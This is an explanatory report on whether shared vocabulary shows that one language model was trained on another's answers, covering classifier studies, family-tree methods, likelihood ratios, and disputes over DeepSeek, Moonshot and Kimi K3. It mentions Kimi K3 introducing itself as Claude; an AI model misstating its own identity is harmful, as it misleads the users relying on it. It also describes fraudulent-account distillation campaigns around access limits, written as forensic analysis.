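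Even model versions with nearly identical names can differ noticeably in style. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, while the stable version used them in 0.7%. An investigator therefore needs samples from the right version, ideally collected around the time the disputed text was written.

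### When the writer is not on the list

An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the names on its list. It usually turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

probability of model *k* = exp(*s*ₖ) / the sum of exp(*s*) over all the candidates

These probabilities always add up to 100%, whoever wrote the text. If ChatGPT scores 4 and four other candidates score 1 each, the formula gives ChatGPT a probability of 83%. If the text fits all five badly, so that ChatGPT scores −4 and the others −7, the result is still 83%, because only the differences between the scores count. A high probability therefore means only that ChatGPT matches the text better than the other candidates do, and the match may still be poor.

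Sun and colleagues tested a classifier on Grok's answers after training it only on five other models. It wrongly labelled 82.8% of the answers as ChatGPT's. Grok could resemble ChatGPT because it learned from ChatGPT's answers, but the label alone doesn't show whether that is the cause.

No list of candidate models can be complete, since companies have unreleased models and anyone can adapt an open one. Even a small adaptation can change a model's word use. Modarres and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B further on mathematics problems. On ordinary prompts, the adapted models could then be distinguished from the originals by words alone 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over adaptations of different strengths.

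One remedy is to allow the answer "none of these". Ko and colleagues tried this with a version of ATLAS that had learned only GPT, Claude and Gemini. It rejected a text if none of its imitations of the three families predicted the text better than the unadapted language model they were built from. It rejected 68% of the texts by Falcon3 7B and 75% of those by Granite 3.0 8B, two small models it had not learned. But it rejected only 0.2% of the texts by Grok 4.7, which it had not learned either. When it had to choose among the three families, it labelled 92% of Grok's texts as GPT's.

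## Do characteristic words pass from one model to another, and can they reveal a teacher?

Characteristic words pass from one model to another. A model trained to imitate a chatbot's answers picks up so much of its style that two quite different models trained on the same answers become hard to tell apart. Identifying a teacher from shared words is much less reliable, because later training can change a student's vocabulary and two models can pick up the same word separately. The most detailed public evidence that one company trained a model on another's answers comes from account and traffic records rather than wording.

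### How a teacher's words reach a student

Characteristic words pass most directly from one model to another when the second is fine-tuned on the first one's replies. DeepSeek used text from its own reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, and it published the results, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. R1's terms also allow anyone else to train a model on its answers.

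How much of the teacher's vocabulary a student model picks up depends partly on how much of the training material the teacher wrote. Suppose a teacher uses "testament" 200 times per million words, and the developer's other examples contain it twice per million. If the teacher wrote half of the material, the word appears 101 times per million in the mixture. If it wrote a tenth, the rate is 21.8, still about 11 times the rate in the other examples.

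A developer can also download or buy answers that somebody else collected. UltraChat is a public collection of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote, so a model trained on it learns from ChatGPT even if its developer has never had an OpenAI account. Buyers of such collections may not know which model wrote the answers. Two companies that train on the same collection will make their models more alike, although neither has copied the other.

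A model can pick up a chatbot's words from web pages without anyone intending it, because any developer who gathers recent pages will collect some chatbot text. That text comes from many models and is mixed with a great deal of human writing, so it should leave a weaker and less specific trace than fine-tuning on one teacher's answers. But nearly every company collects it, so it could explain almost any word that two recent models share.

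### One teacher, two students

Sun and colleagues directly tested whether students inherit a teacher's style. They fine-tuned two base models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, then trained a classifier to tell the two students' answers apart. The shared fine-tuning lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also had the chatbot versions of Llama and Gemma answer the UltraChat prompts, then fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier distinguished the two copies 98.9% of the time, almost as often as it distinguished Llama from Gemma (99.9%). Both copies started from the same base model, so the difference came from the teachers' answers.

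Imitation can therefore override most of the difference between two base models. It is less clear how much of this effect comes from vocabulary, because the classifier also saw layout and punctuation. The students also did not receive the preference training and reinforcement learning that commercial chatbots usually get after fine-tuning. Those stages can change a word's frequency again, as they did with "serendipity" in OLMo. The experiment is close to the best case for finding a teacher, so a real investigation would usually be harder.

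Sun and colleagues also looked for resemblances among finished models. They left out each of six models in turn, trained a classifier on the other five, and recorded which of the five it named as the source of the missing model's answers. The classifier labelled most of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, and did the same with Claude's and Gemini's. If the label identified a teacher, three rival companies' models would all have learned from ChatGPT. That may be true to some extent, at least through web text, but ChatGPT may simply have had the most average style of the models the classifier could choose from.

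The sixth model was Phi-4, which Microsoft trained on a substantial amount of synthetic data. When the researchers removed ChatGPT from the classifier's choices, it labelled 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers as Phi-4's. The ChatGPT model in this test was GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, seven months before Phi-4, so it can hardly have learned from Phi-4. Resemblance alone does not show which model was the teacher, so an investigator also needs dates or other records.

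### Students that don't sound like their teachers

Modarres and colleagues compared three smaller models with the larger models that taught them. They trained a separate classifier for each pair, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often a classifier using words alone identified the right model.

| Teacher and student | Original answers | Surface clues removed | Reworded, surface clues removed |
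|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 71.24% | 70.30% | 62.55% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 99.12% | 97.74% | 81.83% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 69.80% | 66.85% | 59.71% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of results, in which the original answers scored within 1.5 points of the first column.

So a student's vocabulary can differ noticeably from its teacher's. The Llama student was easier to tell from its teacher than the small version of Llama 3.1 was from the large one. Words alone gave the right answer for those two versions 59% of the time. An investigator who expected a student to be a near copy would have wrongly ruled out all three of these teachers.

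These figures are compatible with the inheritance experiment. They show that student and teacher differ, but a student can be easy to tell from its teacher and still be closer to it than to any other model. To find out whether this is so, researchers would have to compare each student with several models that had not taught it.

The method of distillation may also explain part of the gap. NVIDIA made the two Minitron models by cutting parts out of the larger model and training what was left to match its probabilities on existing text. A student trained this way learns to predict other people's writing as its teacher does, and it may never be trained on an answer the teacher wrote. Sun and colleagues' students learned only from a chatbot's answers, so they had much more opportunity to pick up its characteristic words.

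The 99.12% figure is the hardest to interpret. Layout and length alone separated that pair 99.31% of the time, so the two models must have presented their answers very differently. In its results, the paper labels only the teacher as instruction-tuned. If the student was a base model, the classifier may mostly have detected its lack of post-training. Sun and colleagues distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from its chatbot version 96.8% of the time, though the two differ only in post-training.

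### How "slop forensics" works

The best-known attempt to infer a teacher from vocabulary is a free program by Samuel Paech, who also maintains EQ-Bench, a set of tests for chatbots. Paech uses "slop", a common insult for machine-written text, to mean words and phrases that chatbots overuse. *Slop Forensics Toolkit* describes the following steps.

1. The program collects a standard set of texts from each model. By default the prompts ask for creative writing, and Paech's example collects about 100 texts per model.
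2. It counts the words in each model's texts, along with two-word and three-word combinations such as "barely whisper" and "heart pounding chest". It ignores numbers and common words such as "the". The items that a model repeats most form its profile.
3. It merges the profiles into master lists of words and phrases that many chatbots overuse.
4. It turns each profile into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every item on that model's list. It then passes the rows to PHYLIP, software that biologists use to work out family trees from DNA or proteins.

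PHYLIP treats each model as a species and each word as an inherited trait. It looks for the tree that explains the ones and zeros with the fewest gains and losses of words along its branches, a principle biologists call parsimony. If PHYLIP isn't available, the program groups the models by overall similarity instead.

Parsimony works well when changes are rare and a species can get a trait only from its ancestors. Under these conditions, if two species share an unusual trait, a common ancestor is a better explanation than two separate mutations. Chatbots don't fit these conditions well, because the same word can arise separately in two models for several ordinary reasons.

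### A tree with four models and five words

Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood are four invented models. Birch's developer trained it on Alder's answers. Cedar and Dogwood are unrelated to those two and to each other. In this table, a 1 means that the word is on the model's list.

| | whisper | amber | hum | lantern | testament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
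| Cedar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogwood | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four models can form three trees, depending on which models are paired. A word that only one model uses requires one change on every tree, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The only word that helps is "whisper", which Alder and Birch share. If those two are paired, one change on the branch between the two pairs explains why both have the word. Either of the other trees needs two changes to explain it. The tree that pairs Alder with Birch therefore needs five changes in total and the others need six, so choosing the tree with the fewest changes (parsimony) gives the correct one.

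Now suppose that Birch's raters happen to like "lantern", as Cedar's did, so the word joins Birch's list without Birch having learned it from Cedar. The correct tree now counts "lantern" twice, once for each model, which brings its total to six. The tree that pairs Birch with Cedar also has a total of six, so the two trees tie. If Birch then picks up "testament" in the same way, the method selects the wrong tree.

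| Tree | Changes at first | After Birch gains "lantern" | After Birch also gains "testament" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder with Birch, Cedar with Dogwood | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Birch with Cedar, Alder with Dogwood | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Alder with Cedar, Birch with Dogwood | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The software would now join Birch to Cedar and separate it from its real teacher. It would also pair Alder with Dogwood, which have no word in common.

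Real profiles are much longer than five words, so two coincidences would have little effect on them. However, shared raters, AI judges and public datasets can each affect many words at once. If one dataset put 50 words into both Birch and Cedar, a parsimony analysis would count them as 50 separate pieces of evidence for a family relationship, even though they all came from one event.

Turning the profiles into ones and zeros also loses information. A word a model uses constantly counts the same as one that only just made its list, and a word that just missed the list counts as absent. A tree also can't show that a model had several teachers, so the software would have to attach a model such as Tülu 3 to a single branch.

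Biologists often test a branch by resampling the traits at random many times and counting how often the branch reappears. Paech's published steps don't include such a test. Without one, readers can't tell from the tree whether hundreds of words support a branch or only three or four.

### Did DeepSeek switch from OpenAI's models to Gemini?

The program attracted attention because of what it seemed to reveal about DeepSeek. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that OpenAI had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). On 28 May DeepSeek released an updated R1, R1-0528. Paech's trees placed the old R1 near OpenAI's models and the new one near Google's Gemini. Paech suggested that DeepSeek had probably switched from training on OpenAI's answers to training on Gemini's.

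Others thought this plausible. The developer of SpeechMap, a project that tests which political requests chatbots will answer, said that the reasoning R1-0528 displayed before its answers read like Gemini's. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, argued that it would make sense for DeepSeek to generate training data with the best model it could pay for, since it was short of chips but had plenty of money. The developer gave an impression from reading and Lambert gave a motive, but neither offered a measurement.

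The change in vocabulary between versions is better evidence than a resemblance at a single date. DeepSeek said that R1-0528 used the same base model as the previous version, so the change must have come from post-training rather than from the pre-training text.

The change could have come from training on Gemini's answers, but DeepSeek also said that it had used more computing power for post-training the new version. New training can change a model's favourite words without a new teacher, as the differences between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggest. Such a change would not necessarily make R1-0528's words more like Gemini's, though the tree had to place it next to some model.

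The overlap between companies' models was also growing. Models from several developers had begun to use the same unusual name, Elara, for characters in fantasy stories, so the name couldn't identify the teacher of any one of them. Paech's texts were also creative writing. DeepSeek could have used Gemini only for stories, so the texts were poor evidence about how it taught R1 to reason, which was the model's main selling point.

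DeepSeek has answered part of the earlier accusation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told their paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, which includes AI-written text. This reply concerns only the original R1 and OpenAI, so the question about Gemini remains open.

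Nothing made public since then has confirmed the switch. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of collecting answers from Claude, which makes it more believable that DeepSeek would use a rival's model but doesn't show that it used Gemini in the spring of 2025. Google's records of who was using Gemini at the time would be much better evidence than another tree.

### What account records can show

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers got around this through services that resell access.

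| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | The data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | The data and infrastructure pointed to MiniMax, and the timing fitted its product plans |

None of this evidence depends on how the three companies' models write. Anthropic also reports that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours.

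Unlike vocabulary, records like these can show who asked for the answers. They are weaker evidence of what the companies did next, because Anthropic can see requests to its own service but not training on someone else's computers. It infers the purpose from the requests, many of which followed nearly the same template, arrived in huge numbers and concentrated on skills such as coding and using software tools.

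Some of these requests would have passed on little of Claude's wording to a student model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and a student trained on those grades could learn Claude's preferences but not its phrasing. A company could therefore depend heavily on Claude without its model sounding like Claude. Other requests were for written reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student plenty of Claude's prose to imitate.

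The numbers also differ greatly between companies. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total and far fewer than the 2.3 million borrowed examples used for Olmo 3's reasoning models.

Outsiders can't verify most of this because Anthropic's post gives totals and methods but not the underlying logs. The company competes with the developers it accuses, and it used the same post to argue for US controls on chip exports. Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same activity on their own platforms, which would partly corroborate its account. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on attempts to copy their models, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

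Much of the public reaction was unsympathetic to Anthropic, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. Commentators pointed out that Anthropic had faced similar complaints about its own training data, including a lawsuit over books allegedly taken from pirate libraries, which it settled for $1.5 billion. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't affect whether the three developers collected Claude's answers.

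### The accusation against Kimi K3

The US government gave far less detail when it made its own accusation in July. Moonshot presented a new model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, an Anthropic model, to develop K3 (quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). Kratsios described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch quickly between ways of reaching US models, but gave no dates, account totals or logs.

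The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the administration was examining whether Chinese models relied on stolen American technology and would consider sanctions on foreign companies that did this. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not publicly responded to Kratsios and that China's government had rejected similar accusations before. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers point to the lack of evidence, and some highlight K3's technical innovations.

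Sceptics also questioned the timing. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before it could plausibly have distilled Fable 5. Hamit reports that some industry experts similarly doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities.

If the dates are right, this is a good argument against the strongest version of the accusation. It is a weaker argument against Fable having played a smaller role, because a developer can keep training a model after internal tests begin. It also doesn't apply to older Claude models. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting answers from those models, and it later linked more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, according to Inc. Russia.

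K3's answers contained more obvious signs of a link to Claude than vocabulary. In a screenshot that circulated, K3 introduced itself as Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers.

A model that gives a false name offers a much more specific clue to its teacher than one that overuses a word such as "testament". Shared raters can't explain the false name, because raters who enjoy elegant prose have no reason to reward a model for calling itself Claude. Public datasets and web pages could explain it, since both may include conversations in which Claude gives its name. A developer can also filter the name out of its training data with a simple search, so a model that never calls itself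 Claude may still have learned from Claude.

### Which model wrote the answer?

Anthropic made another accusation in September that complicates any test of a chatbot's words. It said that Moonshot had been passing some Kimi users' questions to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's own. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports nearly 300,000 such requests, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. According to 林, Anthropic observed these over ten days. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic also counted more than 12.1 million relayed requests from DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

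Relaying differs from distillation because a distilled student writes its own answers, whereas relaying sends the user's question to an outside model, which answers it. Anthropic says Moonshot did both, saving some of the relayed exchanges and extracting Claude's reasoning to train its own models. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment made outside business hours. China's commerce ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation.

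If Anthropic is right, texts collected through these services may mix the work of two models. Suppose that Claude uses a certain word 100 times per million words and Kimi uses it once, and that the service relays one question in ten to Claude. If the answers are equally long, an investigator who collects them will find the word 10.9 times per million, nearly 11 times Kimi's real rate. This looks just like a habit that Kimi learned from Claude. Paech's program could then place Kimi beside Claude even if Kimi had never trained on Claude's writing.

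The same problem affects the evidence that K3 calls itself Claude. Greenblatt's analysis appeared before 27 July, the date Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights, so the answers probably came from a hosted service. If that service passed any of the questions to Claude, "I am Claude" could have been a true answer. Researchers can rule this out by running the released weights on their own computers. If K3 still calls itself Claude there, it must have learned to do so in training, though its developer could have got the text from Claude directly, from a data vendor or from the web.

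## How strong is a shared word as evidence that one model was trained on another?

A common word that two models share is weak evidence that one was trained on the other. A rare shared phrase can be strong evidence that one model learned from the other's text, or that both learned from the same source, but it doesn't show which model used the phrase first. The most accurate tests for identifying a model's teacher use predictions rather than shared words. They measure how much better the model predicts a suspected teacher's answers than an earlier version of the same model did.

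### What one word is worth

Suppose an investigator suspects that the developer of model B trained it on model A's answers, and finds that both models overuse a certain word. The value of this finding depends on two probabilities: the chance that B would overuse the word if it had learned from A, and the chance that it would do so anyway. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

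odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

Two invented cases both start from a 20% chance that B was trained on A, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25).

In the first case the word is common. Of the models that learned from A, 80% overuse it, but so do 50% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is 80/50 = 1.6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.4 and the probability to about 29%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 100 equally suspected models, 20 learned from A and 16 of those overuse the word, along with 40 of the other 80. So 16 of the 56 models that overuse it learned from A.

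In the second case, B uses a rare phrase that appears in 50% of the models that learned from A and 1% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 50, which raises the odds to 12.5 to 1 and the probability to about 93%.

| | If B learned from A | If B did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability if B uses it | Probability if B doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% | 9% |
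| Rare phrase | 50% | 1% | 50 | 93% | 11% |

Fewer of A's students use the rare phrase than the common word, but the phrase is much better evidence because other models hardly ever use it. "Crucial" is more like the common word, and "goblin", in answers that have nothing to do with folklore, is more like the rare phrase. The last column shows that not finding the phrase does little to rule out that B was trained on A, since half of A's students don't use it either.

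### How likely is a coincidence?

The 93% depends heavily on the share of unrelated models that use the phrase, which is hard to measure. If that share were 5% instead of 1%, the probability would be 71%, and at 10% it would be 56%.

The 1% also has to cover every other way B could have picked up the phrase. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B learned from A, a 30% chance that both developers used the same dataset, and a 50% chance that the models have no connection. The probability that the phrase appears in B is 50% in the first case, 30% in the second and 0.1% in the third. Finding the phrase then raises the probability that B learned from A from 20% to only about 52%, because the shared dataset is almost as likely an explanation. An investigator who forgot the dataset would compare 50% with 0.1% and report a likelihood ratio of 500.

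Searching through many phrases also makes coincidences more likely. Druck and colleagues counted about 3,700 words and phrases that GPT-6 Astra overuses. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of sharing each one, it would share about 37 of them. A critic could publish a list of those 37, and it would look like strong evidence that the model was trained on Astra. To guard against this, the investigator can choose the phrases before looking at the suspected model, or count how many of the 3,700 appear in models that certainly did not learn from Astra.

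### Why ten words are not ten pieces of evidence

Ten common words, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, seem to be strong evidence together. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, which would raise the probability from 20% to 96%.

That multiplication is valid only if the words are independent, meaning that once we know whether B learned from A, finding one word doesn't change the chance of finding the next. Chatbot words rarely are, since many are forms of one verb or appeal to the same raters. If all ten words always appear together, they are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability stays at 29%. If they reflect three separate habits, the likelihood ratio is 1.6³, or about 4.1, and the probability is 51%, compared with 96% if all ten are independent.

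One solution is to measure how high unrelated models score on the same combined evidence. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, did this with 100 small models, all fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B. They trained 50 on reasoning written by a teacher model, Qwen2.5 7B, and the other 50 on reference answers to the same questions. For each of 500 questions, they measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning and turned the result into a likelihood ratio.

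A single question barely distinguished the teacher's students from independent models. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the independent models, it detected only 8.6% of the students. But when Chen and Du combined all 500 questions, every student scored higher than every independent model.

Multiplying 500 ratios also assumes independence, so the product is not a believable likelihood ratio. Chen and Du use it only to rank the suspect against the independent models. Any overlap between the questions affects those models' scores too, so the comparison remains fair. The *p*-value is

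*p* = (1 + number of independent models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (number of independent models + 1)

With 50 independent models, *p* can't fall below 1/51, or about 2%. A test that flags every student and 2% of other models has a likelihood ratio of 50, the same as the invented rare phrase. Even a perfect score in this experiment would therefore raise a 20% suspicion only to about 93%. A stronger claim would need more independent models.

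However, none of the 50 independent models had learned from a different chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can distinguish models trained on Qwen from models trained on, say, ChatGPT. Chen and Du also assumed that the investigator had questions from the suspect model's training data and knew how its developer had trained it. Repeating the experiment with 100 copies of a leading commercial model would be very expensive.

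### Direction and common sources

If models A and B share a phrase, you usually can't tell from the phrase alone which model learned it from the other. The match is about as probable either way, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. Dates can rule out one explanation. If A used the phrase a year before B existed, A can't have learned it from B, though both could still have learned it from somewhere else.

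A developer can make it clearer which model learned from which by planting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its chatbot's choice of words. Nobody else has a reason to produce that pattern, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly learned from the watermarked text. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a detector that found 96% to 100% of the students of each teacher tested, at a threshold of *p* ≤ 0.05. If unrelated models pass that threshold 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is at least 19. A watermark can't show how the text reached the student, since the student's developer could have downloaded it in somebody else's dataset. The method also works only if the teacher's developer planted a watermark.

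It is hard to rule out that two models got a shared word from a common source, because so many models are used to build other models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a program that reads the papers, code and dataset descriptions behind a model and records every other model or dataset that shaped it. For four well-documented releases, the program found 1,060 links, in chains of up to eight steps. The fine-tuning data for one model, DR Tulu, led back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through a system called ScholarQA.

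In several cases the developers had not known about a link. A company could therefore sincerely deny having trained on Claude even if Claude had written part of a dataset it used. The count is a minimum, because the program can find only documented links.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for a shared vocabulary predict different observations, which an investigator can use to tell them apart. In this table, model A is the suspected teacher and model B is the suspected student.

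| Explanation | Which words they share | When B starts using them | Does B's base model overuse them? | Do unrelated models overuse them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's developer trained it on A's answers | Much of A's list, including odd phrases with no obvious appeal | In a particular version, after A's release | Usually not | Rarely, unless they also learned from A |
| Both developers used the same dataset | Habits of whichever model wrote the dataset | After the dataset became available | Usually not | Yes, if their developers used it |
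| Both developers trained on recent web pages | Favourite words of the most popular chatbots | Gradually, as the training text gets newer | Yes | Yes, in most recent models |
| The companies hired similar raters | Words that make an answer sound good | During preference training, regardless of A's release date | Less than the chatbot does | Yes, where raters have similar tastes |
| The companies used the same AI judge | Words the judge prefers, if B already used them sometimes | During preference training, after the judge's release | Less than the chatbot does | Yes, if they had the same judge |
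| People picked up the words | Ordinary words that have become slightly more common | Over several years | Slightly | Yes, slightly |

Odd phrases are the most useful to look for, because two models are unlikely to share one just because the same people rated their answers. The last column is the easiest to check, since anyone can give the same prompts to 20 other chatbots.

The base-model column is becoming less reliable because developers now use models to write, rewrite and filter training text at many stages, as Adhikesaven and colleagues describe. If A wrote part of the text for B's next-word training, even B's base model could have A's habits.

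One version of a model can fit several rows of the table. For example, the change in vocabulary in DeepSeek's updated R1 could have come from a new dataset, a new judge, or training on Gemini's answers.

### Measuring a change instead of a resemblance

The third column suggests a better test than asking whether B resembles A. If B learned from A, B should resemble A more than its earlier version did. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this idea. The test uses a reference model, ideally the version of B from just before the suspected training, and has the following steps.

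1. They give a set of public questions to each candidate teacher and collect the answers.
2. They measure how probable each answer is according to the student, and how probable it is according to the reference model.
3. They calculate a score for every answer:

score = average log *p*(student) − average log *p*(reference)

Here *p* is the probability a model gives to each token of the candidate's answer. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. In a second rule, the researchers sort each candidate's scores from highest to lowest and count how often each candidate has the highest score at a given rank.

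An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Candidate A's answers have an average log-probability of −0.9 under the student and −1.3 under the reference model. Candidate B writes very plain prose, and its averages are −0.6 and −0.7. A test based only on the student's averages would choose B, but B's answers were already easy to predict under the reference model. Subtracting the reference average from the student's gives a score of 0.4 for A and only 0.1 for B. A's score means that its tokens have become, on average, about 1.5 times as probable as they were before the training.

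The investigator needs the probabilities that the student and the reference model assign to words. Anyone can get these from a model with published weights, but many companies don't release them for their commercial chatbots.

### The test on 19 students

Rawat and colleagues trained their own student models so that they would know each one's teacher. They fine-tuned four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on answers from three teachers: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each student was trained on about 1,000 answers to problems from one of two collections, mostly of mathematics. The researchers kept the 19 of 24 students that had improved at mathematics and tested each on problems from the other collection. They also included Google's Gemma 3 27B, which was not used in training any of the students, as a fourth candidate teacher.

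The table shows how often each method chose the right teacher. It covers seven students of Llama and six each of Qwen and GPT-OSS.

| Method | Llama's students | Qwen's students | GPT-OSS's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Word overlap | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Student's probabilities alone | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilities relative to the reference model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

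Word overlap here is the share of short word sequences that a student's answers have in common with a candidate teacher's. It worked perfectly for Llama's students but never for those of another teacher, so an investigator who had tested it only on Llama's students would have trusted it far too much. The student's probabilities alone did even worse and were useful only after the subtraction.

In a separate run with one small Qwen model, the method identified the right teacher after only 32 training examples, whichever of the three teachers had written them. It also remained accurate when the researchers tested the students on programming tasks instead of mathematics.

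The failure of word overlap is a reason to be cautious about methods such as Paech's, but nobody has tried Paech's program on these 19 students. That program counts only a chatbot's favourite words and phrases, whereas word overlap counts everything. Mathematical answers also give a chatbot fewer chances to use its favourite words than stories do.

### Stock phrases

Models trained on Llama's output were probably easy to identify because Llama has such a conspicuous verbal habit. Rawat and colleagues counted three stock phrases in 200 answers from each of three models.

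| Model | Stock phrase | Answers that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | A heading of the form "Step 1" | 200 of 200, about seven times each |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Let's solve this step by step" | 66 of 200 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | "I've got this problem" | 35 of 200 |

These counts aren't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, because the paper doesn't report how often other models use the same phrases. "Let's solve this step by step" is an obvious thing for any chatbot to write. If unrelated models used it in 11% of answers, for example, one occurrence would have a likelihood ratio of only 3 as evidence that Claude wrote the answer. That ratio also wouldn't show whether a student model picks up the phrase.

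A developer can also remove such phrases by changing the instructions it gives the teacher. When the researchers used a prompt that altered Llama's style, their method's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. It rose to 75% when they first showed the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers, so that the teachers wrote in a similar style.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues next tested their method on seven public models whose teacher was known to be DeepSeek-R1. It identified R1 from ten candidates every time. They then applied it to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the teacher.

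The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. The researchers used its November 2024 preview as the reference model. R1, released between the two in January 2025, scored highest on both sets of problems by a wide margin. Since the dates fit and the reference model is a close relative, R1's answers may well have been part of the final QwQ's training data, directly or through a dataset.

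The result for R1 itself is weaker. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top, but the reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller base model. The score therefore reflects every difference between the two models, including R1's training to reason at length. In a separate check on Llama students, replacing an instruction-tuned reference with a base model cut accuracy for GPT-OSS's students from 100% to zero.

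The researchers also looked for unusual characters, which o1 and its successor o3 use more than other models do. They scored o1's answers twice, once as written and once with every unusual character replaced by a code. The two scores differed by between 0.057 and 0.073 for four models they had trained on o1, and by at most 0.037 for models with no known connection to it. For R1 the difference was 0.937, about 13 times the largest difference for the models trained on o1. A difference that large is hard to interpret, and the unsuitable reference model may account for some of it. DeepSeek has denied that R1 copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

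GPT-OSS has no earlier version to serve as a reference, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a far older OpenAI model. R1 and the QwQ preview scored highest and o1 scored low. These scores could mean that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on its Chinese competitors' answers, or that GPT-OSS, R1 and QwQ resemble one another because of o1. The unusual characters also appeared in GPT-OSS, and R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1. The low score for o1 is not strong evidence against this second explanation, since OpenAI releases only summaries of o1's reasoning. Rawat and colleagues call their conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

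### Where the method fails

Hidden reasoning is a serious problem for the method. When the researchers gave it only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, its accuracy on R1's known students fell from 100% to zero. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so an outsider would often have too little text to test whether another model was trained on them.

Choosing the best candidate is also easier than deciding whether any candidate was the teacher. To decide that, the researchers required the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin on both sets of problems. They then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the method would wrongly name another model. It never did when they had set the margin using other students of the same teachers, but it named a wrong model in five of 19 cases when they had set the margin without any of the removed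 teacher's students. A real investigation is closer to the second situation, because the investigator doesn't know which model was the teacher. The stricter test also detected only one of Llama's seven students.

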